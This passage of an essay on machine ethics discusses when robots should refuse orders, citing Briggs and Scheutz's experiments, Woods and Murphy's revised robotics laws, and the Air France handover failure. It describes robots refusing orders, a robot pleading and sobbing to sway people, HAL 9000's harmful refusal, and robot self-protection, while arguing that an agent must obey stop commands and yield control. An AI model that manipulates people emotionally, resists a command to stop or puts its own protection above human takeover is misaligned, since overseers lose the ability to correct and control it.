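Even an attentive, quick supervisor may give a harmful order. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, published in Scientific American, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz argue that robots should be able to refuse such orders. They consider careless or malicious people a more immediate danger than rebellious machines. In one of their examples, a distracted owner thinks a household robot has reached the dining table and tells it to pour olive oil. The robot is still in the kitchen, so it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire.

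They programmed a small humanoid robot to ask five questions about an order before it obeys:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do so now?
- Does its relationship with the person oblige it to obey?
- Would obeying break a rule, for example by causing needless damage?

In a test, a person told a robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused, explaining that there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into the person's arms. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that the robot would have believed a liar too, so the reliability of a refusal depends on the information behind it.

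A robot's refusal also influences people, even when it is unjustified. In another experiment, participants told a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had apparently just built. When the robot complied at once, every participant had the tower knocked down. When it protested, pleaded and finally made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing, although only the cans were at risk. A robot's refusal should explain the hazard and avoid appeals to sympathy, because people may otherwise withdraw an order they had good reason to give.

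The right to refuse is much narrower than the right to act on one's own initiative. The table applies the distinction to three examples from Briggs and Scheutz, though the last column is not theirs.

| Order | Refusing | Acting on its own initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pour the oil, while the robot is next to a hot stove | Keep the bottle upright | Switch off the stove |
| A prankster tells a care robot to fetch him a pizza, while the elderly woman in its care is asleep | Stay with her | Call the police |
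| Drive faster on an icy road | Keep to the current speed | Pull over and end the journey |

A mistaken refusal usually causes a delay, because the agent withholds only what someone ordered, whereas an agent that acts on its own initiative can do things that nobody considered. This is why Weld and Etzioni let their planner refuse an order but did not want it to look for dangers that other people might cause. Some of the actions in the last column are sensible, and a designer could permit a specific one, such as switching off the stove, much as the Air Force permits one manoeuvre in a dive.

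Refusing can also cause harm. Briggs and Scheutz mention HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which endangers an astronaut by refusing to let him back into his spacecraft. An agent that controls a door, a brake or a medical device should therefore have less freedom to refuse than one that pours oil.

The distinction also explains why an agent should not be free to refuse a command to stop. An agent that ignores such a command keeps doing something its supervisor no longer wants, so it is acting on its own initiative. If an abrupt halt would be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway, the command should make the agent go to the nearest safe place and stop there.

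### Freedom to protect itself, and to hand over

David Woods, an expert on automation safety at Ohio State University, and Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, proposed a replacement for Asimov's laws in 2009. Gorder (2009), in *Want responsible robotics?*, gives all three:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
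2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the other two laws.

In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the website of her research centre, CRASAR, Murphy explains that she was tired of engineers treating Asimov's laws, a literary device, as a standard. One researcher had told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's ban on injuring humans because it avoided people, but it did so only because it avoided sources of heat. Murphy and Woods kept to three laws only to mirror Asimov's, and she agrees with Woods that it would be better to start afresh.

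Their first law makes people responsible for the whole arrangement, including its staffing. By this standard, the main failure at Überlingen occurred before either aircraft took off, when managers accepted that one controller would work alone at night. Under the second law, a passer-by such as the prankster in the park may reasonably ask a care robot to move out of the way, but not to leave the woman in its care.

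Woods and Murphy's proposed third law makes autonomy a safety requirement because a robot will meet situations that its designers did not predict. Woods gives the example of a robot at a ledge, which should not drive off unless a person needs it to. A spacecraft built to Wan and colleagues' design could protect itself by refusing such an order. Under Woods and Murphy's law, self-protection must not prevent a person from taking over, so Cassini could have protected itself for 20 years but would still have had to obey its final order to dive into Saturn.

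A sudden transfer of control can be dangerous. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft had seemed normal until then, and the pilots had to take over at night with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognize the problem in time. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had followed the common safety rule of returning control to a person when something goes wrong.

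How much freedom an agent needs depends on how quickly someone can take over. Hobbs and Li suggest that people approve each action when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in route planning. When people are too slow to approve each action, they can watch and intervene. When regular contact is impossible, the agent may have to work independently. A supervisor who makes many errors or suffers from approval fatigue is of limited use even when available.

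An agent can make the transfer easier by first reaching a state that is safe to leave alone for a while. For example, a software agent that runs into trouble halfway through moving a database needs permission to finish the current step or undo it. It can then stop, report what it has changed, and wait. Without that permission, it would have to hand over a half-moved database to someone who may need an hour to understand what happened.
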